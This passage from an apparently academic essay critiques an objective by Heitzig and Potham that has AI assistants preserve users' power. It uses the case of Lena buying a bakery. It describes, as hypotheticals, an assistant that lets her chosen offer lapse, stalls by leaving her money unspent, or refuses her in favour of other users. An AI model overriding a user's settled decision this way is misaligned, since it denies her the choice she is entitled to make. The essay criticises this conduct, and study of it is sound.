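Heitzig and Potham argue that their objective would give a system reasons to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. If they are right, the objective would help with Clark's worry about systems with a settled welfare goal. Their argument is theoretical, and they leave testing to a companion paper.

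The main objection is that an assistant can give someone more options while overriding a choice she has already made. Suppose the assistant lets the bakery offer lapse and uses the time to secure three other options for Lena's money: a share in a café, a small rental apartment and a pastry course in Paris. With the pension and the checking account, she now has five certain options. Her power has risen to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, but she has lost the only option she asked for. The metric cannot reflect that loss because it treats all her possible goals alike.

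Obeying her creates a related problem. Once the assistant has paid for the bakery, she can no longer spend the money on anything else, so the purchase reduces these three options to one, just as the pension does. A system designed to preserve her power would therefore have some reason to leave the money unspent. Heitzig and Potham's objective also gives it a reason to act, because an assistant that always stalled would never let her have the bakery, and owning a bakery might open up other options. But the objective gives the option she chose no more weight than the ones she rejected. People often choose to close off options, for example by marrying or signing a long lease, and respecting their choices includes letting them do so.

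The objective also covers whole populations and gives the most weight to the people with the least power. A system serving many users could therefore have a reason to turn Lena down in favor of someone with fewer options, which would be a matter of fairness rather than paternalism.

Heitzig and Potham deliberately leave people's actual goals out of their objective, because goals change and a system may be unable to identify them. This helps in Lena's case because an assistant that doesn't guess at her deeper goals cannot cite them as grounds for overruling her. The objective is most useful before a user has decided. It would give the assistant a reason to keep the seller's offer open while Lena thinks, and to warn her before an option disappears. After she has decided, the assistant still needs a separate rule requiring it to carry out her decision.
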